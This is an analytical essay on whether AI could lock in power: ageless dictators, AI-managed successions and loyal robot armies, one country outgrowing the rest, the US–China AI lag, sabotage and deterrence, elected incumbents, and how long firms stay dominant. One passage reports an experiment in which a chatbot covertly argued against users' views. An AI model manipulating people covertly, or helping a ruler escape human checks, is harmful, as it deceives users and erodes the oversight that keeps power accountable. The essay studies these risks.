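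Longer lives alone would not keep most dictators in power for long, because the people around them usually remove them before old age does. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg estimates that dictators would gain four extra years in power, based on a statistical model of how age affects the risk of losing office. The dictators in his data ruled for about 12 years on average.

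If removing ageing raises the average from 12 years to 16, ageing makes up a quarter of the hazard, because the total falls from 1/12 (0.083 a year) to 1/16 (0.063). But the benefit of removing one cause depends on how large the competing causes are. The table shows what would happen if AI also removed nine tenths of the hazard from every other cause.

| Other causes of losing power | With ageing | Without ageing |
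|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 years | 16 years |
| Nine tenths removed | 37 years | 160 years |

Ending ageing adds four years in the first row and more than 120 in the second. The true gap in the second row is probably larger, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age and few rulers would reach 37 years in office. Sandberg's estimate is a good guide to the effect of curing ageing in today's dictatorships, but a poor guide for dictatorships with loyal robot armies.

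An average can also hide a few rulers who last far longer than the rest. Suppose 98 out of 100 ageless dictators ruled for 16 years each and the other two ruled for 1,000 years each. Those two would account for 56% of all the years of dictatorship. Historical data cannot rule this out, because every dictator in the data was ageing. If all dictators faced the same constant hazard of 1/16 a year, only about one in 500 would last a century, so the danger comes from rulers who are much more secure than average.

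Stalin may have been such a ruler. Caplan put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still have been ruling in 2018 at 80%, and Sandberg disagreed. Caplan's figure implies a hazard of about 0.3% a year from 1953 to 2018. At the average hazard for ageless dictators, the chance would have been less than 2%. Stalin had already killed most of his rivals and kept power for decades, so the average probably understates his chances, but his hazard would have had to be about one-eighteenth of the average for Caplan's figure to be right.

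A cure for ageing could also make heirs impatient, as Tullock's argument implies. If domestic rivals had been the only threat to kings under primogeniture, the average reign would have been about 135 years. If impatient sons had raised depositions to the rate in elective monarchies, the average would have been 25 years, only slightly longer than the actual average of 21.6. It would have been 16 years at the deposition rate for kings whose brothers were next in line. A ruler could refuse to name an heir, but then his supporters would have no plan for replacing him if he were killed.

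### Instructions that outlive the ruler

Rulers have often tried to control what happens after they die. Louis XIV's will limited the powers of the Duke of Orléans, who was to govern France for Louis's five-year-old heir. The day after Louis died in 1715, the country's leading law court set those limits aside, and Orléans restored the court's right to object to royal edicts. Both the court and Orléans gained by ignoring the will, and nobody enforced it.

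AI could provide the missing enforcement if robot soldiers obeyed the kind of stored mind that Forethought describes. AI that controlled the treasury could also promise to keep paying loyal supporters after the ruler's death, which would give them less reason to desert him when he fell ill.

*In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that ageing leaders' arrangements for the succession already limit the next leader's power, though only for a time. An AI system left to enforce those arrangements would not retire or die, so the limits might become permanent. The next ruler would then be more like an administrator, unable to change course the way Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping did.

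Having an AI rule after a founder's death would not keep the founder himself in power. North Korea's constitution named Kim Il Sung eternal president in 1998, four years after he died, but his son made the decisions. If an AI ruled instead, the founder's policies could last without any person holding the dominant position.

### Who inherits command of the machines

AI might do more for a regime by managing the succession than by keeping the ruler alive. China's Yongzheng Emperor, who had come to power after a long feud among his brothers, arranged his own succession in 1723 by writing down the name of his chosen son and hiding it in a sealed box behind a plaque in the palace, for officials to open when he died. Everyone knew there would be an heir, but no prince could gather followers as the known heir. The next four emperors came to the throne under this system without a war of succession.

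A secret heir has no time to build the power base that Meng considers essential. An AI could hold the army and the treasury for him and hand them over when the ruler died, so that he would have plenty to use against rivals but nothing to use against the ruler. The AI could also refuse to serve anyone who had killed the ruler, just as courts stop murderers from inheriting from their victims. This would solve much of the crown-prince problem without extending anyone's life.

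AI would solve the problem of succession only if nobody could tamper with the machines before the handover. When Mao died in September 1976, control of his bodyguards helped decide the succession. Within a month, the unit that had protected him arrested his widow and three of her allies. In an automated state, engineers with access to the AI might have the same opportunity to intervene.

Illness would be harder for an AI to handle than death. In November 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, obtained a statement from seven doctors that the 84-year-old president, Habib Bourguiba, was unfit to govern. The constitution made the prime minister next in line, so Ben Ali took over. If an AI accepted such statements, whoever controlled the doctors could remove the ruler, but if it rejected them all, a ruler with dementia would keep command of the army until he died.

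Each handover would also bring a new risk. If 13% of successions ended a regime, as they did among the 79 dictators, a regime would have about a 50% chance of surviving five in a row. If AI cut the risk to 1%, that chance would rise to 95%. But a regime that changed rulers every 16 years would go through 62 successions in a thousand years, and even with a 1% risk at each, it would have about a 54% chance of surviving them all.

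## Whether foreign rivals and new technology would still unseat the dominant

China's Daoguang Emperor came to the throne in 1820 under the sealed-box system, without a war over the succession. In 1842 a British fleet that included iron steamships forced his government to give up Hong Kong and open five ports to foreign trade. His dynasty kept the throne until 1912, but China lost its dominant position in East Asia because it had not industrialised as Britain had.

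A ruler with loyal machines could lose in the same way to a country with better ones. That depends on whether rivals could copy the leader's technology faster than the leader improved it, and on what they would do if they could not.

### How often one power has dominated its neighbours

Many scholars of international relations expect states to combine against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. Modern Europe fits this balance-of-power theory. The historian Ludwig Dehio described six attempts to dominate the continent, from the Habsburg emperor Charles V to Hitler, and all six failed.

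Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the theory on eight cases from outside modern Europe. Each case was an international system, a group of states that all have to take account of one another's actions. Usually one state came to dominate, rather than a balance holding. The table lists six of these dominant powers and how each lost its position.

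| System | Dominant power | How its dominance ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Middle East | Assyria | Babylonians and Medes destroyed its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BCE |
| Warring States China | Qin | Rebels brought down the dynasty within 15 years of its victory in 221 BCE |
| Ancient India | Maurya empire | It shrank after Ashoka died in about 232 BCE, and a general later killed the last emperor |
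| Mediterranean | Rome | Invaders and rival generals broke up the western half in the fifth century |
| Mesoamerica | Aztec empire | Spaniards and their native allies captured its capital in 1521 |
| East Asia | China | Britain, Japan and other industrial powers defeated it between 1842 and 1895 |

Eight counterexamples are enough to refute a universal law, but they do not show how likely a leader is to succeed, because they are not a random sample.

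Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why coalitions fail. Every threatened state benefits if the others stop the leader, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to them. A weak neighbour may do better by joining the leader in return for a share of the gains. Reforms that would strengthen a country also tend to hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them. A country that led in AI could exploit all these weaknesses, for example by offering cheap access to its systems to any government that stayed out of a coalition.

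In a companion article, Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that domination is most likely when the leader can govern what it conquers well enough to gain strength from it, and when no new power enters from outside. Both conditions weaken the case that rivals will keep bringing leaders down. AI officials and police could make conquered territory much cheaper to govern. Newcomers from outside the system or from its edges helped end the dominance of Assyria, Rome, the Aztecs and China, but today's system covers the whole Earth.

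Scholars disagree about whether one country dominates now. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the United States is still the only power of its rank, partly because other states have not constrained it through alliances or arms. A reply published by the Cato Institute uses much the same indicators to conclude that American dominance is already over.

### How technology reaches the followers

Countries that were first to build an important weapon have rarely kept it to themselves for long. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. But nuclear weapons then spread slowly, partly because the countries that had them worked to stop others from getting them, and only nine countries have them today.

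Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that when industrial technology changes which country leads, the outcome depends most on how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, rather than on who invents it or dominates the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories, and overtook Britain. In the 1980s Japan looked set to overtake the United States because of its strength in electronics, but American businesses used computers more widely and Japan fell back.

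If AI follows this pattern, a country with slightly worse models but more factories and engineers could overtake the country that invented the technology. But Ding's theory rests on only three industrial revolutions. All three needed many trained people to spread the new technology, whereas AGI could do much of that work itself.

Technology has spread very unevenly. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Britain still lost its lead to other industrialised countries. The main danger to a dominant state has therefore come from a few close rivals, and such a state could lose its lead even if most of the world never caught up.

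### Whether a lead in AI could feed on itself

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that AI's total thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's, so research effort would grow far faster once AI contributed about as much as people. At that pace, a country one year behind would lack about ten years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate.

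Suppose two economies start out the same size, and the follower keeps growing at 3% a year while AI speeds up the leader's growth. The table shows the leader's share of their combined output.

| Leader's growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 10% | 58% | 66% | 79% |
| 30% | 76% | 91% | 99% |

If the follower copied enough technology to grow at 20% while the leader grew at 30%, the leader would have 83% after 20 years instead of 99%. If the follower matched the leader's growth after a few years, the gap would stop widening.

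A lead would feed on itself if larger economies also grew faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why this could happen after AGI. At present, a country that earns more cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI it could spend its extra output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. A simple version of this makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size, so that output after t years is

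Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc produces 60% of the world's output and grows at 6% a year at first, while the rest of the world produces 40% and grows at 4%. If they share no trade or technology, the leader's share rises to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. The equation gives the leader infinite output before the end of the seventeenth year, so something would have to slow its growth before then.

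Trade among other countries makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with each other, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow that of the United States. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of the world's output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

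No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. A leading country or alliance might accept a temporary loss or separate its economy gradually, but it might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A single government could prevent such a split more easily than an alliance could.

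Forethought is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy. They can steal designs, take robots apart, or train their own models on the answers of better ones. They can learn which methods work even from a public announcement. American AI companies would also compete to sell their systems to foreign manufacturers. A German factory might use American AI to build robots, which would leave both the robots and the experience of making them in Germany.

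Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Current American policy partly encourages that spread. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and describes a plan for global dominance through technology exports. Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but would also give those countries technology to copy. Secrets might be easier to keep if AI did the research, since foreign spies would have far fewer human researchers to recruit.

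A country that outgrew all the others might later lose its lead. Once it had discovered nearly everything worth discovering, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. It could keep its lead by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of that energy could stay dominant even after everyone had the same technology.

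### How fast AI leads close

China is the United States' closest rival in AI, and most of its leading companies publish open-weight models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap is smaller than ever, and that the models that did so over the previous year were all Chinese.

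Other measurements put China further behind. NDTV reported that a study by the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. None of these comparisons include the stronger models that American companies have not released.

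The gap may also depend on the task. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. About ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 tests for which Moonshot published results. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Because Moonshot chose the tests, the results are evidence that Chinese models were close but don't show that they had caught up.

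Better algorithms help followers match older models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who knew the latest methods could match a year-old model with a sixth of the computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with an eleventh of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to GPT-5's 150 from the previous August. A sixfold yearly gain would explain only about a 2.4-fold saving over that time. Moonshot may have learned from the outputs of better models, or the estimate of GPT-5's training computation, which Epoch labels speculative, may be too high.

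If more efficient algorithms leak, they help followers catch up, because a follower would not need the largest data centres to use them. A leader that keeps them secret is more likely to stay ahead. A country with more chips could also run more experiments, so it might keep finding better algorithms first.

Chips are the best evidence for a lasting lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15%. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, China's supply would take about 21 months to reach the present American level, but if American supply grew equally fast, the United States would still have five times as much. Even if both countries had the same AI model,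 the one with five times the computing power could run far more AI workers.

The lag in models has stayed within months for at least a year, so for now the Chinese developers are following the American ones at a roughly steady distance. How much power such a lag gives the leader depends on the speed of growth. If two economies follow the same path, one of them L months behind, and output doubles every D months, the leader's share of their combined output is

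1/(1 + 2^(−L/D))

If output doubles every 30 years, as it has in recent history, a leader four months ahead of a single follower has 50.2% of their combined output. The leader's share would be 56% if output doubled every year, and 94% if it doubled every month. The fact that followers have stayed close during ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence that they would stay close in power during explosive growth.

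### Deterrence and sabotage

All these calculations assume that rivals would not attack the leader as it pulled ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they would. A country that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage could hack its AI systems, cut the power to its data centres or bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage any attempt at dominance.

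Sabotage that delayed the leading programme by four months would cancel a four-month lead, even if the programme survived. But the sabotage might have to be repeated. In about 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran soon replaced them.

Governments would also have to recognise the decisive moment and be willing to risk war over it, and past governments have often held back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it building an atomic bomb, nor did it use its own four-year monopoly to take over the world. An AI lead could be harder to see than a weapons test, since a better algorithm might run in a data centre that looked the same from outside. If progress were fast enough, the leader might gain the means to block sabotage before its rivals agreed on what to do.

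A country that had fallen behind could also defend itself with nuclear weapons. Russia produces only about 2% of the world's output, yet no country can conquer it without risking its own cities. The country leading in AI would have to find its rival's submarines and intercept nearly every missile before it could safely ignore the threat. AI might eventually make that possible, but a large share of world output alone would not.

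Deterrence therefore makes it harder for one country to rule the world, but it also makes existing regimes safer from foreign armies. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke up, but they did not protect it from its own officials and republics. If AI removed that internal danger while nuclear weapons continued to prevent invasion, several regimes could last a long time side by side.

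### A world with no outside rival

If one government ruled the whole world, no foreign army could remove it. Judging by past cases, this would directly benefit an individual ruler only slightly. Foreign intervention accounted for only 16 of the 303 forced exits of dictators in Svolik's data, so removing it would raise the average time before a forced exit from about 7 years to 7.4. A state would benefit more, because foreign enemies helped bring down most of the dominant powers in the table above.

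Those figures also leave out the pressure rivals exert without invading. Rivals shelter exiles and arm rebels. They show a regime's subjects that people elsewhere live better, which Caplan gives as one reason Soviet communism declined. They also punish governments that stop adopting new technology, as when the Daoguang Emperor lost Hong Kong. A world government would face none of this pressure, so it could survive that degree of stagnation.

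A world government could still break up from within. Qin had defeated every rival state in the Chinese system, and rebels destroyed it within 15 years. An alliance that had outgrown everyone else might split, as the bloc of 51 people could. Loyal AI would help most against these internal dangers, so a world government without loyal AI might last no longer than Qin did.

New outsiders could also appear if people settled in space. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away, so an order from Earth would take over four years to get there, and news of a rebellion would take just as long to come back. A government could send AI systems with the settlers to enforce its rules without waiting for orders, but it would have to trust them to stay loyal for as long as the settlement lasted.

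## Whether elected incumbents would become harder to remove

Democracies can remove a leader through elections held every few years, without an invasion, a coup or the leader's death. Most of an elected leader's risk of losing power therefore falls on a few known dates. If leaders had a 50% chance of winning each election and terms lasted four years, half of them would be gone after four years. If AI raised that chance to 90%, removing half would take seven elections, or 28 years. A leader might also use AI to avoid a fair election altogether.

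### How much it helps to hold office already

The incumbency advantage is the extra chance of winning that comes from already holding office. It is hard to measure because a candidate popular enough to win once will probably be popular next time too. To avoid this problem, Lee (2008, *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections*) compared districts where a party had barely won a seat in the US House of Representatives with districts where it had barely lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups of districts should be alike except for which party holds the seat. Between 1946 and 1998, barely winning raised a party's chance of winning the seat again by 40 to 45 percentage points, and its share of the vote by about 8 points.

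Gelman (2011) points out in *Regression discontinuity designs* that these figures measure the party's advantage, not the individual member's. Erikson and Titiunik (2015) add that the method counts a member's personal advantage twice, because it compares a party that barely won, and so has an incumbent next time, with one that barely lost and has to run against an incumbent. If the 8 points were entirely personal, being an incumbent would be worth about 4. Gelman also relays an objection by Devin Caughey and Jas Sekhon, who found that close House races are far from random. In 2015, Andrew Eggers and colleagues checked more than 40,000 close races and did not find the same problem in other American elections or in nine other countries.

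In the House, most of the incumbency advantage has since disappeared. Jacobson (2025), in *The 2024 presidential and congressional elections*, estimates that incumbency was worth 8.6 points of the vote in 2000 and only 1.2 in 2024. FairVote's *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy* (2024) gets 1.1 with a different method. An earlier article by Jacobson, *It's Nothing Personal*, links the decline to growing party loyalty, which has made voters less willing to support a member of the other party just because they know the name.

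US House members still rarely lose. Ballotpedia's *Annual Congressional Competitiveness Report, 2024* (2024) cites data showing that in every cycle from 1964 to 2022, at least 85% of members who sought re-election won. They win mainly because most districts favour their party. Safe House seats have not protected the party holding the White House, which lost it in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

Outside rich democracies, holding office can be a handicap. In *The Incumbency Curse*, Klašnja and Titiunik (2017) found that a Brazilian mayor's party that barely won re-election was 15 points less likely to win the following election than one that barely lost. They attribute this to term limits combined with weak parties. A mayor who cannot run again has less reason to govern well, the party cannot control him, and voters then punish the party. But in *Sources of the Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, Avelino Filho,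 Biderman and Desposato (2022) found a large advantage for Brazilian legislators, so the handicap depends on the office as well as the country.

Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, applied Lee's method to national elections since 1945. Parties that narrowly won were 10 percentage points more likely than the runners-up to be in power six months after their term was due to end, though the estimate is imprecise and the advantage disappeared within three years. In autocracies, narrow winners were 14 points less likely to win the next election, yet 20 points more likely to be in power after their term should have ended. They stayed by postponing or cancelling elections, or by holding unfair ones. In the least democratic fifth of countries, governments held 17% of elections more than six months late or not at all, compared with 2% in the most democratic fifth.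 The figures for autocracies are less reliable, because the narrow winners there were suspiciously often in power already.

### Why governments lose votes

A government usually gets fewer votes than it did at the previous election, a loss political scientists call the cost of ruling. *The Cost of Ruling* (Nannestad and Paldam, 1999) puts it at about 2¼% of all votes cast for a normal term, based on 282 elections in 19 established democracies. The loss was nearer 5% in the 1990s. This is compatible with an incumbency advantage, because a party can lose votes in office and still do better than it would have in opposition.

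Nannestad and Paldam consider three explanations for why governing parties tend to lose votes. Each decision a government makes may anger a different minority, until the minorities add up to a majority. Governments may also move policy further left or right than voters in the middle want, so those voters switch sides to pull it back. Nannestad and Paldam prefer the third explanation, that people react more strongly to losses than to gains, so even an average government disappoints them. Some of the fall in votes may also be statistical, since parties tend to enter government after an unusually good result.

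*Cost of ruling as a game of tones* (Thesen, Mortensen and Green-Pedersen, 2019) used 20 years of Danish news to test another explanation for why governments lose support while in office. Among governments that had served equally long and faced similar economies, those with more accumulated bad news lost more support. If the bad news caused the loss, a leader who controlled the news could avoid part of it.

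Ruling parties may not lose votes steadily. *The Cost of Ruling* (2022), a study of elections for US state governors, found that the ruling party's vote share stayed about the same until the election it lost, when its share fell by 12 points on average. A government that has won several elections comfortably may therefore be no safer than a new one.

### The elections of 2024 to 2026

In 2024, governing parties lost vote share in every developed country that held a national election, the first time this had happened in almost 120 years of data, according to the Financial Times. Britain's Conservatives fell from 44% of the vote to 24%. The political scientist Philip Cowley notes that the party had avoided the usual loss of votes from being in government at every election from 2010 to 2019. Botswana's ruling party lost power after 58 years. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as Mexico, where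 the governing party won easily.

Inflation was a common cause. US inflation peaked at 9% in June 2022 and then fell, but more than 40% of Americans still rated the economy poor in 2024 because prices had not come back down. Jacobson also shows that few votes had to change. The average swing to Donald Trump was 2.2 points across all states and 1.9 in the six that changed sides.

Results since then have been more mixed. In 2025 voters removed the governments of Germany and Bolivia but kept those of Canada and Australia. Japan's Liberal Democrats, whose coalition had lost its majority in 2024, won a landslide in February 2026. In April, Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán after 16 years, although his allies controlled most of the media and he had rewritten the electoral rules. Those rules favoured the largest party and helped give his opponents two thirds of the seats. In November the Democrats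 won the US midterm elections against President Trump's Republicans. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors feared the result would slow the construction of data centres.

### Whether AI persuasion would favour incumbents

AI is already better than skilled people at some kinds of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

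A government might prefer to influence voters without their noticing, for example through the chatbots they use every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

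This is only partly reassuring about secret manipulation. A four-year term contains 26 eight-week periods, and nobody knows whether the effect would accumulate, level off or fade over that time. The experiment measured views on only one policy, and people change their minds about a policy more easily than about which party to vote for.

A government and its opponents can both use AI to persuade voters openly. If their AI were equally good, their efforts would largely cancel out, though a little-known challenger might gain more than a leader voters already had an opinion about. Incumbents would benefit if they could stop their rivals from using AI this way, or make AI companies favour the government.

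The cost of ruling gives a rough idea of how much one-sided persuasion would matter. Nannestad and Paldam found that results in parliamentary systems vary around the average loss with a standard deviation of about 4½ points. The table assumes that a government loses office if its vote falls by more than one point, that this margin is the same at every election, that results follow a normal distribution, and that terms last four years.

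| One-sided persuasion | Chance of winning each election | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 6.6 years |
| Worth 1 point | 48% | 7.7 years |
| Worth 2¼ points, cancelling the cost of ruling | 59% | 9.7 years |
| Worth 7 points | 90% | 40 years |

Persuasion that shifts the vote by a point or two could decide a close election, but it would not keep a party in power for generations. Shifting the vote by seven points at every election would require something closer to control of what voters hear. Even that might not work when voters can judge for themselves, as Americans could with grocery prices in 2024 and would if they lost their jobs to AI.

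### Leaders who avoid a fair vote

Elected leaders can stay in office more reliably by changing the rules than by persuading voters. In May 2021 the party of Nayib Bukele, El Salvador's president, used its new majority in the legislature to dismiss the country's top constitutional judges. Their replacements ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had been understood to forbid. He won it in 2024 with about 85% of the vote, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Bukele was popular because the murder rate had collapsed, and he probably would have won a fair election in 2024, so the changes matter most if he becomes unpopular.

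Leaders who try to stay beyond their mandated term usually succeed. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counted 110 such attempts between 1945 and 2024, and 87 of them (79%) succeeded. Only about half of ordinary coups succeed. Leaders who extended their own rule also tended to last longer afterwards than leaders who had taken power in a coup. Zhu's list includes non-democracies and omits leaders who wanted to stay but didn't try because they saw that they would fail, so 79% overstates the chance for a typical elected president.

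The leaders who succeeded did so without advanced AI. Even if AI had prevented all 23 failures in Zhu's data, the success rate would have risen only from 79% to 100%. A larger danger is that more leaders would try. Zhu argues that plotters attempt coups mainly when they expect to succeed, and the same is probably true of presidents. If so, AI would make the most difference in strong democracies, where leaders now expect to fail.

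### Which of the obstacles depend on people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote, 190 to 0, to end it. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag them out, but his troops did not do so. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If robots that obeyed the president had been sent instead, they could have kept the legislators from voting.

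Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, announced in December 2022 that he was dissolving Congress. The army and police refused to support him, Congress removed him within hours, and the police arrested him. President Mamadou Tandja of Niger got further, dissolving the court that opposed him and holding a referendum to extend his rule, but soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. A leader with an automated army would have had much less to fear in either country.

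Courts have stopped some leaders without help from soldiers. Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum in 2010 that could have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. In February 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council overturned a ten-month delay to the presidential election, and the opposition won the vote in March. Both presidents obeyed the rulings. AI would leave the judges in place, but if it freed a president from needing the consent of soldiers and officials, the president could ignore a ruling at less risk. A president with a large enough majority can already replace the judges, as Bukele showed.

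Elections also depend on the officials who run them. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there, and Raffensperger refused. If software registered the voters and counted the ballots, whoever controlled it might be able to change a result without any official's cooperation. Paper ballots that rival parties can recount by hand would protect against this cheaply, however good AI became.

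An army is much harder to keep staffed by humans, because a country that refused to automate might lose a war to one that did. Replacing most soldiers would probably take longer than one term, so voters would have a chance to remove a leader who was doing it to stay in power. They would have less reason to object if successive governments automated the army gradually for defence. The first president willing to misuse the army could then inherit one that was already automated.

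## Whether leading companies would keep their markets

A company's customers can leave at any time and a rival can buy it, although no general or voter can remove it. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) followed more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. A company's risk of disappearing was roughly the same at any age. Half of the companies disappeared within about ten years, regardless of industry, so they lasted about as long as Chinese emperors did.

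### What a company's disappearance means

Daepp and colleagues counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Their estimates of a company's half-life range from 7 to 12 years, depending on how they treated companies that were still reporting sales when the data ended. The lowest estimate excludes those companies, so it is probably too low.

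Few of the companies disappeared because they failed. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of the exits, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. If bankruptcy and liquidation had been the only ways to disappear, the half-life would have been about 130 years instead of ten and a half. That figure exaggerates how safe the companies were, because the database gives no specific reason for 28% of exits, and some takeovers rescue a company that is about to fail.

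Losing a market is also different from ceasing to exist as a company. Mobil stopped being a separate company when it merged with Exxon in 1999, but the combined company led its industry. Walmart overtook Sears as the largest American retailer in about 1990, but Sears did not file for bankruptcy until 2018. According to Schweizer Monat, the speech-recognition company Nuance could not compete with Amazon's Alexa, so it retreated to niches such as health care, and Microsoft bought it in 2021.

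A constant hazard cannot explain how long the oldest companies have survived. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies faced a hazard of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 would reach their hundredth birthday and none would reach their two-hundredth. Yet the Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, lasted until 2006. Some companies must face a far lower hazard than average, though a company can survive for a long time without dominating its market.

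### How long leaders stay ahead

Economists have long disagreed about whether market leaders keep their positions for long, partly because they had no standard for what counts as long. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, proposed comparing how long leaders last with how long they would last if market shares drifted at random. Under random drift, a leader whose lead has shrunk is as likely to recover as to lose more ground. Shares can still move far from their starting point and take years to return, so a company might lead for twenty years through luck alone.

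Sutton compared this benchmark with 45 Japanese industries between 1974 and 1999, choosing Japan partly because mergers there were rare. Over 15 years the runner-up overtook the leader in 11 industries. The expected number under random drift was 14.7, with a 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9, so the difference could be chance. In another test, Sutton took 18 industries where the top two had already changed places and divided the remaining years in half. Under random drift, each industry would have an even chance of another change in the second half, which would mean nine changes, but only five occurred. The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that in at least some industries, leaders were more likely to stay ahead than they would be by chance.

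The individual industries had little in common. Cash register makers kept overtaking each other as electronic machines replaced electromechanical ones and networked systems then replaced those. Margarine makers also introduced new products constantly, but their market shares hardly moved because each company quickly copied whatever sold well. In beer, the leading firms matched each other's new bottles and cans throughout the late 1970s. But when Asahi launched a dry beer in the 1980s, its rivals responded slowly, and Asahi rose from fourth place to second. In these cases, leaders were most at risk from products they could not copy or did not think worth copying.

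*Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measured how often one of the four largest firms in an American industry had dropped out of that group four years later. An earlier version, *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (2020), reports that such displacement became more common for several decades after 1970, then much less common after 2000. *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023) reports that by 2023 the overall rate was half its 2000 level. For banks, the four-year rate fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s.

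The table converts these results into half-lives, assuming a constant hazard for the leaders.

| Position | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Listed North American company, 1950–2009 | about 10 years |
| Place among the top four US banks, 1990s | 17 years |
| Place among the top four US banks, 2010s | 26 years |
| Japanese market leader's lead over the runner-up | 37 years |

At the 2010s hazard rate, a bank would have a 7% chance of staying in the top four for a century. If AI halved that rate again, the chance would rise to 26%, so decay would slow, but the bank's position would be far from locked in.

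The recent stability may also be a return to an older pattern. Turnover among the 100 largest American firms has fallen back to levels last seen in the 1970s, according to a summary of the research by Michel. The strategy scholar Victor Manuel Bennett measured persistence differently and found that it peaked in the mid-1980s, fell until about 2000 and then rebounded. Neither pattern fits the idea that computers have steadily entrenched leading firms since businesses began using them.

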